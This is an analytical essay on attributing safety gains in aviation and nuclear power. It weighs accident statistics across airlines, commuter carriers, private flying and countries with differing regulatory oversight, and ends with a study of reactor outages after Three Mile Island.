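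When a safety improvement needs both a device and a rule requiring it, each can be credited with the whole improvement. Suppose a country has 10 terrain accidents a year. A new warning device would reduce them to 1, but no airline will buy it unless the government requires it. If either the device or the rule were missing, there would still be 10 accidents. Each is responsible for all 9 avoided accidents in the sense that none would have been avoided without it, so their shares of the credit add up to 200 percent.

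Now suppose that some airlines would buy the device voluntarily:

| Device available | Rule in force | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

Removing the device would bring back all 9 accidents, while removing the rule would bring back 5. Their shares are therefore 100 percent and 56 percent, which still add up to more than 100 percent. An analyst could force the total to 100 percent by averaging each one's contribution over the two possible orders of introduction, which would give the device 72 percent and the rule 28 percent. But a government deciding whether to keep the rule needs to know that it prevents 5 accidents a year, which the 28 percent figure does not show.

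Shares of credit can also add up to too little. If a cockpit warning and a controller's radar alert would each have prevented the same accident, removing only one would not have let it happen. Each would therefore get zero credit, even though the accident would have happened if both had been missing.

The value of the TAWS rule depends on how many airlines would have installed the device anyway, and how soon. The 15 terrain accidents of 2005 involved aircraft that still lacked it nine years after the NTSB's recommendation. This suggests that availability alone did not put the device in the aircraft that most needed it. However, the accidents do not show how many of those aircraft's owners would have bought it a few years later without a legal deadline.

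## Commuter airlines and private flying as comparison groups

Comparing types of accident helped to isolate the effect of terrain warnings, but it works less well for CRM or company reporting programs, which could prevent many types at once. Testing these programs requires a comparison with operators that flew in the same years without them. Two possible comparison groups in the United States are commuter airlines and general aviation. Commuter airlines fly small, mostly propeller-driven aircraft between small towns and larger airports. General aviation is civil flying other than scheduled airline and charter services, and much of it is private.

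### Private flying since the 1960s

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-14. U.S. General Aviation Safety Data* covers 1960 to 1999. Here are some of its rates beside those for large airlines, all per 100,000 flight hours:

| Year | General aviation: accidents | General aviation: fatal accidents | Large airlines: accidents | Large airlines: fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 31.05 | 3.22 | 1.77 | 0.192 |
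| 1975 | 13.87 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.054 |
| 1980 | 9.86 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 0.014 |
| 1990 | 7.77 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| 1999 | 7.05 | 1.26 | 0.29 | 0.011 |
| 2024 | 3.69 | 0.72 | – | 0 |

The fatal accident rates for 2024 come from the National Safety Council. The 3.69 figure comes from AOPA, a pilots' association, as reported in AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026).

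The fatal accident rate in private flying is less than a quarter of what it was in 1965, even though private flying lacks most of the institutions that airlines have. It is still far more dangerous than airline flying, partly because private flights are shorter and so involve more takeoffs and landings per hour.

Many of the remaining accidents are the kind a second pilot or a dispatcher might prevent. AOPA classified 642 of the 902 noncommercial airplane accidents in 2024 as pilot-related. Fuel management was a factor in 106 accidents, and the most common weather accident began when a pilot flying by sight entered cloud or poor visibility.

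### Estimating the hours

Private owners, unlike airlines, don't have to report how many hours they fly. The FAA instead surveys a sample of registered aircraft owners by mail or online, as NTSB's *Current Procedures for Collecting and Reporting U.S. General Aviation Accident and Activity* describes, and extrapolates their answers to the whole registry. Any error in the estimated hours becomes an error in the accident rate.

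Between 1990 and 1994, for example, general aviation accidents fell by 10 percent. The FAA's estimate of hours flown fell by 22 percent, so the official accident rate rose by 15 percent. If hours had really fallen by only 10 percent, the accident rate would not have changed. According to the news site AVweb, the NTSB concluded that the true risk had probably changed less since 1985 than the FAA's data suggest. It thought the number of active pilots and the amount of fuel sold might be better measures of how much people fly.

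The same problem affects recent figures. AOPA counted fewer accidents in 2019 than in 2018, but General Aviation News' *GA accidents down, but fewer flying hours nudge accident rate up* (2021) reported a higher accident rate because estimated hours had fallen. In the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), fatal accidents fell by 20 percent between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, while the fatal accident rate fell by 28 percent. The rate fell more because estimated hours rose by about 12 percent.

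Organizations also disagree about which accidents to include. For 2024, AOPA gives a rate of 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and the FAA gives 0.68. Both rates imply about 29 million flight hours, but AOPA counts 164 fatal accidents and the FAA counts 195.

### What the gap can test

Private pilots received some of the same safety measures as airlines, but not most of them:

| Measure | Large airlines | Private flying |
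|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting to ASRS | From 1976 | From 1976 |
| Two-pilot crews | Standard | Uncommon |
| CRM training | Spread from about 1980 | Uncommon |
| Dispatchers who help plan and follow flights | Yes | No |
| Airline-style government oversight | Yes | No |
| Ground-proximity or terrain warnings | From 1974 | By 2005, but only for turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats |
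| Company programs for employee reports and flight data | From the mid-1990s, at some airlines | Mostly no |

Both groups could use ASRS, so any benefit they shared equally doesn't affect the gap between them, and the gap can't be used to measure that benefit. Private flying's accident rate shows little sign of a benefit from ASRS. It fell by about 5 percent a year in 1970–1975 and 7 percent a year in 1975–1980, then barely changed until 1985. The slightly faster decline after ASRS began depends on an estimate that flight hours rose 26 percent.

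CRM is easier to test, because airlines adopted it and most private pilots did not. General aviation had 21 times as many accidents per hour as large airlines in 1975, 37 times as many in 1980 and 39 times as many in 1990. Most of the increase came before CRM, and the ratio hardly grew in the 1980s as the training spread. These are single years, and airlines had only 19 accidents in 1980, but the result fits the other evidence that CRM did not greatly reduce total airline accidents.

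Airlines have reduced fatal accidents more than private flying has. Between 1990–1996 and 2002–2010, the airlines' fatal accident rate fell by 70 percent, from 0.030 to 0.009 per 100,000 hours. Fatal accidents in general aviation fell by only 24 percent, from 414 a year in 1990–1996 to 315 a year in 2002–2008, according to counts that GAO reproduces. If private flying hours stayed roughly constant and airlines had improved only as much as private pilots, the airline rate would have been about 0.023, but the actual rate was about 60 percent lower.

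That 60 percent includes everything that improved for airlines but not for private pilots in those years: terrain warnings, newer jets, CAST's measures, company reporting programs and perhaps the delayed effects of CRM. Airlines received these together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. To separate the effect of CRM from that of terrain warnings, for example, a researcher would need a group that had one without the other.

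### Why the scale changes the answer

Absolute and percentage changes can give different answers in a difference-in-differences comparison, and the disagreement grows when the two groups start as far apart as airlines and private flying. Suppose that airlines adopt a reform and private pilots do not:

| Group | Accidents before | Accidents after | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
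| Airlines | 4 | 2 | −2 | −50% |
| Private flying | 10 | 8 | −2 | −20% |

In absolute terms, the reform had no effect. But if airline accidents had fallen by 20 percent, as private pilots' accidents did, airlines would have had 3.2 instead of 2, so in proportional terms the reform appears to have prevented 37.5 percent of the accidents expected without it.

If private flying instead falls from 10 accidents to 7, the two answers conflict. Measured in accidents, airlines improve by one less than private pilots, so the reform appears harmful. Measured in percentages, airline accidents fall by 50 percent and private flying accidents by 30 percent, so the reform appears to help.

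With real accident rates, the absolute scale gives an impossible result. General aviation's fatal accident rate fell by 0.93 per 100,000 hours between 1990–1996 and 2024. Airlines started at only 0.030, so the same absolute drop would have brought their rate to about −0.90.

Percentages make more sense, because a shared improvement such as better weather forecasting probably prevents a similar share of accidents in each group. But comparing percentages assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the reforms, and they had not done so before the reforms. Between 1965 and 1975, the fatal accident rate fell by 72 percent for airlines and 32 percent for general aviation. The airline figure is based on only nine fatal accidents in 1965 and three in 1975, but a difference in that direction is plausible because airlines were switching to jets. Some of the later 60 percent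 may therefore reflect a difference between the groups that began before the reforms.

### Commuter airlines after 1978

Commuter airlines are a closer match for large airlines, since both fly paying passengers on a schedule with professional pilots. Savage reports that commuter airlines were at least six times as risky as large jets in the late 1970s. In 1978 the FAA overhauled the safety rules for commuter airlines, raising pilot qualifications and training standards and requiring more thorough maintenance and more safety equipment.

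Commuters then improved quickly. These are accidents per million departures, from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-10* and its table for large airlines:

| Year | Commuter airlines | Large airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| 1985 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 1990 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1996 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The commuter airlines' rate fell by 86 percent while that of large airlines rose. Commuter airlines improved far more in both absolute and percentage terms, so the choice of scale doesn't matter here. ASRS and better air traffic control are unlikely to explain the difference, since large airlines had them too.

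The new rules are one likely cause, but the aircraft also changed. In 1978, 74 percent of the commuter fleet had piston engines. By 1994, 74 percent had turboprops or jets, which are more reliable. The share of passenger miles flown on aircraft with fewer than 20 seats fell from 80 percent to 21 percent. Savage considers the new aircraft the main explanation.

Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, give more credit to the rules. They compared commuter airlines of different sizes before and after 1978. Their figures for deaths are per million passenger boardings, and the last column adds serious injuries to the deaths:

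| Commuter airlines | Deaths, 1970–78 | Deaths, 1979–85 | Change in deaths | Change in deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | −3% | −46% |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | −63% | −69% |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | −69% | −60% |

Oster and Zorn argue that the largest commuter airlines barely improved because they already did most of what the rules required, whereas smaller ones had to change. Comparing the two is a good test in principle, because a rule should most affect the companies furthest from meeting it. But the pattern is much weaker when serious injuries are counted along with deaths. The largest airlines then improved by almost half, and the smallest improved less than the middle group. Whether a crash kills or injures people is partly luck, so the combined figures are probably the better guide.

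The smallest airlines pose another problem for this argument. Many of the 1978 changes did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, which these airlines were most likely to fly. Yet the smallest airlines' death rate fell by 69 percent, the most of any group. Either the rules that did apply were very effective or something else was helping.

The causes of the accidents don't settle how much credit regulation deserves. Deaths from equipment failure fell from 1.07 to 0.35 per million boardings, which accounts for about half of the overall improvement. Stricter maintenance rules could have caused this, but so could turbine engines, which have fewer moving parts. Deaths from pilot error fell from 0.46 to 0.05, and the new pilot qualifications are a more natural explanation for that drop than the engines.

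The timing of the improvement is also some evidence that the rules helped. The commuters' accident rate fell by about 20 percent a year in 1980–1985 and 7 percent a year in 1985–1996. Rules that took effect at one time should produce an early drop, while gradual fleet replacement should spread the gains more evenly. However, Savage's fleet figures cover only 1978 and 1994, so they don't show whether commuters bought many of their turboprops early, which could also explain the early drop.

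A rough calculation suggests that the switch in engines explains only part of the fall in the accident rate. If turboprops and jets never had accidents and piston aircraft became no safer, cutting the piston share from 74 to 26 percent would reduce the accident rate by 65 percent, well short of the actual 86 percent. If turboprops and jets had a quarter of the piston aircraft's accident rate, the reduction would be only 45 percent. These are shares of aircraft, not of flights, so the switch could explain more if airlines flew their turboprops more intensively than their piston aircraft.

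The rules and the aircraft probably both made a large difference, but their effects are hard to separate even in principle. The FAA set stricter requirements for larger aircraft, so an airline that replaced a nine-seat piston aircraft with a 30-seat turboprop got a better aircraft and stricter rules at the same time.

### Moving commuters under airline rules

In March 1997 the FAA began applying its large-airline rules to scheduled aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. Savage expected these rules to cover more than 98 percent of flying on commuter airlines. The official commuter accident rate then jumped from 3.1 per million departures in 1996 to 11.3 in 1998 and 19.3 in 1999.

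Most commuter flights had moved into the large-airline category, and annual commuter departures fell from 3.5 million to 0.7 million. The flights that remained used the smallest aircraft, which have more accidents, so the stricter rules did not make commuter airlines more dangerous.

Adding the two categories together avoids this problem:

| Period | Accidents per million departures | Fatal accidents per million departures |
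|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 3.7 | 0.51 |
| 1998–2002 | 5.0 | 0.34 |

Moving aircraft between categories therefore doesn't fully explain the increase in total accidents. The rate of fatal accidents fell by about a third, or by 46 percent excluding the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. Even the 46 percent drop could be due to chance, since it is based on comparing 18 fatal accidents with 16.

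The new rules also had little room to improve commuter safety. In 1994–1996, commuters had 0.58 fatal accidents per million departures and large airlines had 0.48, so most of the gap had closed before the rules changed. Any effect is also hard to measure, because the statistics after 1997 don't separate out the commuters that came under the new rules, and terrain warnings and CAST's measures arrived soon afterwards.

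The remaining small commuter aircraft still had 3.7 times as many accidents per departure as large airlines in 2010, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and 2.3 times as many in 2011, according to *Absolute Zero* (Darby, 2012). Their lighter rules may explain the difference, but so may their smaller size, and the 2010 figure is based on only six accidents. Neither group had a fatal accident in either year.

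### Professional crews without airline rules

Corporate flying comes closer to separating the effects of good crews and aircraft from those of airline regulation. Companies that fly their own staff typically use professional pilots and well-equipped aircraft but operate under general aviation rules. GAO found that corporate operations accounted for 14 percent of general aviation's estimated flight hours but only about 1 percent of its fatal accidents.

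Those shares imply that the fatal accident rate in corporate flying was about one-fourteenth of the general aviation average. That average was 1.26 per 100,000 hours in 1999 and 1.10 in 2015 (the 2015 figure is from AIN's *NTSB*, 2017), so the corporate rate was probably around 0.08 or 0.09, compared with 0.009 for large airlines in 2002–2010.

Corporate crews thus had less than a tenth of the average risk in general aviation, even without airline-style oversight, which is evidence against crediting that oversight with most of the difference between private and airline flying. But the airlines' rate was still roughly a tenth of the corporate rate, so regulation, dispatchers, larger aircraft or better airports could have had a large effect.

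The estimate is rough because GAO considered the FAA's survey of flight hours unreliable, and because 1 percent of fatal accidents is only about three a year. The FAA also regulated corporate operators, licensing their pilots, certifying their aircraft and, by 2005, requiring terrain warning systems in most of their jets.

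## Government oversight and accident rates across countries

The FAA regulates American airlines, commuter carriers and private pilots, so comparing them cannot show how much a national regulator matters. Comparing countries might, because some governments inspect their airlines closely and others hardly at all. But countries with weak regulators usually also have less money, older aircraft and worse airports.

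### How auditors score oversight

ICAO writes international safety standards but relies on governments to enforce them. Its auditors assess whether a government can do so, not whether its airlines are safe. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes 790 questions in eight areas: legislation, the organization of the aviation authority, licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports. The score, called effective implementation, is a percentage:

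effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A government with satisfactory answers to 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 percent. The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024.

The FAA gives foreign regulators a pass (Category 1) or a fail (Category 2). According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a single deficiency, such as missing laws or regulations, is enough to fail. The ratings began in 1992 and cover only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or share flight codes with an American airline, so they probably leave out many of the weakest regulators.

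IATA audits airlines, not governments. In December 2024 its registry listed 440 airlines and its manual contained 916 standards, according to an IATA fact sheet. IATA's members must stay on the registry, but applying is optional for other airlines.

### Written rules and actual inspections

ICAO also scores eight elements of oversight, from passing laws to correcting known problems. Five of them show how far practice can lag behind the rules:

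| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

West and Central Africa scores above the world average for its laws but far below it for inspecting airlines and resolving problems. Every audit question counts equally toward the total score, so a government can raise its score by passing laws that it lacks the inspectors to enforce. Nigeria's aviation authority scored 90 percent for legislation and 62 percent for aircraft operations in an audit reported by BusinessDay.

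Inspectors are scarce partly because airlines pay better. AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007) reports on the first 53 countries in a broader ICAO audit introduced in 2005. About half had too few flight operations inspectors, and 68 percent had no formal program for checking that airlines followed the rules.

### Do the scores predict accidents?

ICAO compared those early audits with accident rates by region and found a relationship that AeroSafety World called "extraordinarily strong." According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO again reported a correlation between audit scores and accident rates a few years later. Neither account includes a correlation coefficient or a margin of error. A regional comparison also has few data points, and regions with low scores differ from the others in many ways besides oversight.

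The accident rates are uncertain too. *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Africa's rate fell from 12.13 accidents per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on seven accidents, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16. A small country can go years without an accident, whatever its regulator does.

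Data on individual airlines are more plentiful and give better evidence than a regional correlation. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe*, studied 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. They used the same method as Madsen and colleagues' near-miss study, giving each airline its own baseline, and controlled for the airlines' finances. Airlines had fewer accidents where laws were stricter, law enforcement was stronger and air transport infrastructure was better. But the measures describe a country's legal system broadly, so they don't isolate the aviation regulator, and countries often improve their courts, airports and regulators at the same time.

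IATA's analysts cited deficient government oversight as a contributing factor in 33 percent of accidents over five years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Judging the effect of oversight also requires knowing what share of all flights took place under deficient regulators. If that share were also a third, a third of accidents would involve such regulators even if oversight had no effect.

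ICAO's estimate of its audits' impact uses a weaker baseline. Its chart compares actual fatal accidents since the program began in 1999 with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued. If the accident rate had fallen as fast as passengers' risk of death worldwide, it would have dropped by more than 80 percent in 25 years, so the chart would show a large improvement even if the audits had no effect. ICAO does also credit technology and other measures.

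### Audited and unaudited airlines

IATA describes its audit as "demonstrated to improve safety performance." IATA (2023) reports 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005 for airlines on the audit's registry and 3.49 for other airlines. The gap varies from year to year, with the accident rate for audited airlines 53 percent lower in 2010 and 75 percent lower in 2022.

In 2025, audited airlines had 30 accidents and unaudited airlines had 21, but the unaudited airlines' accident rate was 2.6 times as high. With so few accidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

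The same figures are a reason to doubt that the audit caused the difference. IATA's members had 21 accidents in 2025, or 0.72 per million flights. Subtracting those from the audited airlines' total leaves nine accidents among audited non-members, which made about 1.5 million flights, judging by the published rates. That is roughly 6 accidents per million flights, more than twice the rate for unaudited airlines. Nine accidents in one year are too few to show that audited non-members are more dangerous, but they suggest that IATA's members, many of them large, established airlines, account for most of the audited group's advantage.

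European regulators treat an airline's quality and its government's oversight as separate matters. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the European Union, judging some home regulators too weak, has banned some of their airlines even though they met IATA's standards. Comparing audited airlines under strong and weak regulators would help separate the effects of airline quality and government oversight on accident rates.

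### Barnett's three groups of countries

Barnett compares countries because governments make many of the important safety rules for airlines and airports. He sorts them into three groups. In 2018–2022, the lowest-risk group included the United States, most of Europe, China, Japan and Australia. The middle group included Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa, and the third contained every other country. The table gives the risk of death per passenger boarding from the two MIT News accounts of his work:

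| Group | 2008–2017 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 1 in 33.1 million | About 1 in 80 million |
| Middle | 1 in 7.4 million | About 1 in 80 million |
| Highest risk | 1 in 1.2 million | About 1 in 2.2 million |

The last figure follows from Barnett's estimate that risk in the third group was 36.5 times the risk in the first. These numbers and the worldwide average imply that the third group had about one-seventh of boardings but around 85 percent of deaths.

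The first two groups tied only because of one crash, in 2022, when a China Eastern airliner went down and killed 123 of the 153 passengers who died in those groups over the five years. Without that crash, the first group's risk would have been at most a fifth as high.

In *Airline Safety*, Barnett first grouped countries by economic development. He then moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group because, in 2008–2017, China had only one death per 79.6 million boardings and Eastern Europe had none. This grouping describes the data more accurately, but it widened the gap between the first two groups from a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Because the promoted countries were chosen for their good records, their later results are also prone to regression to the mean.

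Barnett found less variation between nations in the traditional rich-country group than chance alone would produce. These countries have different regulators, so the result gives no sign that differences among well-funded regulators affect deaths. But it is only weak evidence that they have no effect, because even a lopsided split of crashes between airlines is unlikely to be statistically significant (Czerwinski and Barnett, *Airlines as baseball players*, 2006).

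### Why risk fell in the weakest group

Risk per boarding roughly halved in the third group between 2008–2017 and 2018–2022, although many of its governments still had poor inspection scores. Safer aircraft, terrain warnings and other causes that cross borders could explain much of the decline. But oversight was also improving. West and Central Africa's score for continuing inspection rose from 34.5 to 48.5 percent between 2014 and 2024, so national regulators may have contributed too. The remaining 36-fold gap suggests that conditions in these countries still matter a great deal.

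The trend in this group also depends on whether risk is measured per boarding or per flight. Its risk per boarding fell by two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, but its risk per flight was 1 in 800,000 in both 2000–2007 and 2008–2017. The periods and groups do not match exactly, but the two measures can diverge if large aircraft become safer while small ones do not. Worldwide, aircraft in fatal crashes carried an average of 62 passengers in 2008–2017, compared with 102 on all flights.

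Foreign authorities and IATA's auditors check airlines that fly large jets abroad, while a small domestic airline may face only its own government's inspectors. If small domestic airlines improved least, international pressure may have helped more than national oversight, though these averages cannot confirm it.

### Income, fleets and conflict

Income alone doesn't explain the differences in death risk between countries. Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, recalls that he originally divided the middle group into places that had reached rich-world living standards, such as Singapore, and poorer industrializing countries, such as India. The two subgroups had almost identical death risks in 2000–2007, and their combined risk per flight was seven times that of the richest group.

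Barnett wondered whether culture was responsible, since people in these countries tended to defer more to authority, which could discourage a copilot from challenging a captain. But by 2008–2012 the middle group's risk had fallen from 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 6.6 million, only three times that of the richest group. South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths in those five years. Culture is unlikely to have changed fast enough to explain this improvement.

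In a regression on 68 countries, Enomoto and Geisler (2017) found that lower income and greater deference were both associated with more crashes. Their other predictors were the number of flights, severe weather and individualism. They did not include a measure of oversight, so the income result may partly reflect better regulators, which richer governments can more easily afford.

Richer airlines also fly newer jets. Airbus' fatal accident rates for the two most recent generations of jets differ by a factor of 3.5, which would explain only a small part of a 36-fold gap. Older jets and small propeller aircraft could explain more, but regulators also influence which aircraft stay in service and how well airlines maintain them.

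Based on Barnett's estimates, crime and terrorism accounted for only about a sixth of the risk of death on developing-world jet flights in 2000–2005. A passenger had a 1 in 2 million chance per flight of dying in an accident and a 1 in 10 million chance of dying from crime or terrorism.

### Different airlines on the same routes

The effects of airports, terrain and air traffic control are hard to separate from the quality of the airlines. Barnett dealt with this by comparing rich-country and developing-country airlines on jet flights between rich and developing countries. From 1987 to 1996, according to NEXTOR (2019), a university aviation research group, rich-country airlines had the equivalent of 4.03 crashes that killed everyone on board in 2.5 million of these flights, and developing-country airlines had 4.98 in 3 million. The risk of death was about 1 in 600,000 per flight for both.

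Rich-country airlines had a death risk of 1 in 8 million on domestic flights. Their risk was about 13 times as high on routes to developing countries, even though their home regulators were the same. This suggests the airports, air traffic control and terrain on those routes mattered a great deal.

Equal risk on shared routes does not show that developing-country airlines were generally as safe as their rivals. The airlines that flew to rich countries were probably the best in their own countries, with better aircraft and more scrutiny from foreign regulators. The crash counts are also so small that one group could have been three times as risky as the other without a detectable difference. In 2000–2005, the two groups again had equal risks on shared routes, at 1 in 1.5 million, but all airlines on those routes together had the equivalent of only about 4.5 accidental crashes.

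Governments oversee airports and air traffic control as well as airlines, and ICAO's audits cover all three, so explaining accident rates by airports partly overlaps with explaining them by government oversight. The comparison is evidence against blaming the airlines alone, but it doesn't show how much safety could improve if governments oversaw airports and controllers better.

### Before and after a failed rating

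A better test would follow individual countries as their oversight improved or deteriorated. ICAO's repeat audits allow this, but the scores are volatile. Of 89 repeat results over ten years, 50 rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall rise as a sign that its program works, but the sample is not random, because ICAO chooses countries partly on their past results and documented progress. If much of the change in scores is noise, it would also weaken any correlation between scores and accidents, even if good oversight prevents many accidents.

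FAA downgrades have clearer dates, but countries that fail the FAA's assessment do not always have poor safety records. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA lowers Israel's aviation safety standard rating to 2* reports that Israel failed, although Barnett has consistently placed it in his safest group. Israel is so small that a few years without crashes cannot show that the FAA was wrong.

The FAA acted on Indonesia after a series of crashes, according to Pacific Standard's *Are Some Airlines Just Too Dangerous to Fly?*, so any later improvement could be regression to the mean. The FAA let Indonesian airlines keep their existing level of service to the United States under closer scrutiny, which could also have affected safety independently of what Indonesia's regulator did.

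Even a case with clear dates, such as Mexico's, can reveal little. The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 because its laws or regulations were insufficient for effective oversight. Mexican airlines could keep flying their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones. This gave the government a commercial reason to meet the standards, and AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2023) reports that the FAA restored the Category 1 rating in September 2023.

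The restored rating is evidence that Mexico's oversight improved, at least by the FAA's standards, but not that flying became safer. Suppose Mexican airlines made 500,000 flights a year and had the worldwide rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. They would average 0.2 fatal accidents over the 28 months of the downgrade, with an 81 percent chance of none. If weak oversight had doubled the risk, the chance of none would still be 66 percent. The FAA may also have downgraded Mexico long after its oversight deteriorated.

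Combining FAA downgrades from many countries could produce a useful estimate of how oversight affects accident rates. With a baseline of about 1.3 accidents of all kinds per million flights, about 8 million flights under downgraded regulators would give a good chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. A researcher would need comparison countries with similar fleets and incomes, and would have to exclude the crashes that led to the downgrades.

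## Reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island

Reactor accidents are even rarer than airline crashes, but unplanned outages used to be routine. In the late 1970s, American reactors averaged about ten per year of operation, enough for researchers to compare individual plants. The risk of an unplanned outage roughly halved in the decade after Three Mile Island. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reforms.

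### What scrams measure and what they miss

Most unplanned outages begin with a scram. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, explain why frequent scrams are dangerous. A scram at high power puts sudden mechanical and thermal stress on equipment, which can cause a second failure while the crew is dealing with the first. Operators who see scrams often may also become careless about emergency procedures.

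Having fewer scrams also means relying less often on safety systems that sometimes fail. At Salem 1 in February 1983, the breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor failed to open twice within a few days. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) records that a manual shutdown followed about three seconds later.

But a dangerous defect can go unnoticed for years without causing an outage. Of the 47 plants that David and colleagues studied, Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk before the accident, at a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident.

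Most scrams are also fairly harmless. Since 1988 the NRC has excluded scrams without further complications from its list of events that could have led to core damage, because they carry so little risk. Halving the number of outages therefore doesn't imply that the risk of a meltdown halved.

Operators might also have avoided outages by letting reactors run in worse conditions. David and colleagues think this is unlikely, because reactors scram automatically when they exceed set limits and the NRC was watching those limits closely. Better instruments did let some plants adjust the limits and avoid unnecessary scrams. Avoiding these scrams still improves safety, because even an unnecessary scram stresses the equipment.

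### The NRC's response

In the year after the accident, the NRC introduced an action plan that focused on operator error, aimed at reducing it through redesigned control rooms and better training. US utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. Their training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of operating plants rose by 66 percent. INPO, which accredits training programs, also pushed for this expansion.

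The NRC inspected plants more often and required more detailed reports. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a 1984 rule that required plants to submit a detailed report on every event involving a reactor trip. Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Counts of reactor trips therefore avoid the main problem with counts of pilots' voluntary reports, which can rise or fall with pilots' willingness to file.

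In the late 1980s, closer monitoring also led to shutdowns lasting several years at plants the NRC considered unsafe. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 51 outages of more than a year at 41 reactors, including some outside the late 1980s. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008), 36 of these outages were needed to restore safety levels.

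The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames long reactor shutdowns partly on the NRC's failure to detect violations before they multiplied. A long shutdown can be evidence of a strict regulator, but also of one that acted too late.

### A model of 5,349 operating periods

David and colleagues studied every US plant above 200 megawatts that entered commercial operation before 1976. They timed each period of operation that began between 1976 and 1991, from startup to the next outage.

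Counting outages per calendar year would exaggerate the improvement, because a plant that is already shut down can't have an unplanned outage. The study's figures imply that the plants were running about 75 percent of the time in 1976–1979 but only 67 percent in 1986–1991. The risk of an unplanned outage is also high in the first days after a restart, then falls and stays fairly steady, and rises again if the plant runs for a long time.

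The researchers used a proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of an outage at each moment for a plant that is still running. In simplified form:

risk after t days = baseline(t) × exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline describes how risk normally changes during a run. The x terms adjust for the time since the last refueling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. The term a takes a separate value for each plant in each period, so it captures differences the other terms do not explain. Raising a by 0.69 doubles the risk. If a run ended in a planned outage, the model uses only the fact that the plant ran that long without an unplanned one.

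The table gives the adjusted risk, averaged across plants, below rates calculated from the study's totals:

| Measure | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating periods | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length in days | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Unplanned outages per year of operation | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Adjusted risk relative to 1976–79 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 95 percent interval | – | 0.73–0.87 | 0.46–0.56 |

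The unadjusted rate fell by 59 percent and the adjusted risk by 49 percent. If a plant had a constant 3 percent chance of an unplanned outage each day, for example, it would have a 40 percent chance of running for 30 days without one. Cutting the daily risk by 49 percent would raise that chance to 63 percent.

Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any. Together, those 27 plants lost 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement power. Their owners therefore had a financial reason to make the same improvements the NRC wanted.

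If better training drove the improvement, operator errors should have fallen more than equipment failures. Outages that plants traced to operator error did fall more per year of operation, by 76 percent compared with 61 percent for equipment failure. But outages traced to neither cause became more common. If some of these were really operator errors, the difference could disappear, because outages from operator error and from neither cause together fell by only 49 percent. Equipment failures are also an imperfect comparison, because training maintenance staff could have prevented them too.

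### Had the plants stopped learning?

David and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their results how much the reforms contributed, but they argue that the timing suggests a major role. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly after about ten years. Yet the average risk fell by 0.20 between the first two periods and by 0.29 between the last two, when most of the plants were in or entering their second decade. The reforms took years to complete, so one would expect their benefit to be delayed.

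The acceleration is less clear than it looks. The midpoints of the first two periods are five years apart and those of the last two are six years apart, so the average annual fall went from 0.040 to 0.048. A steady decline of 6 percent a year would have produced a risk of about 0.74 in 1980–1985, within the study's interval of 0.73–0.87. But the argument requires only that improvement continued when the gains from ordinary learning should have been running out.

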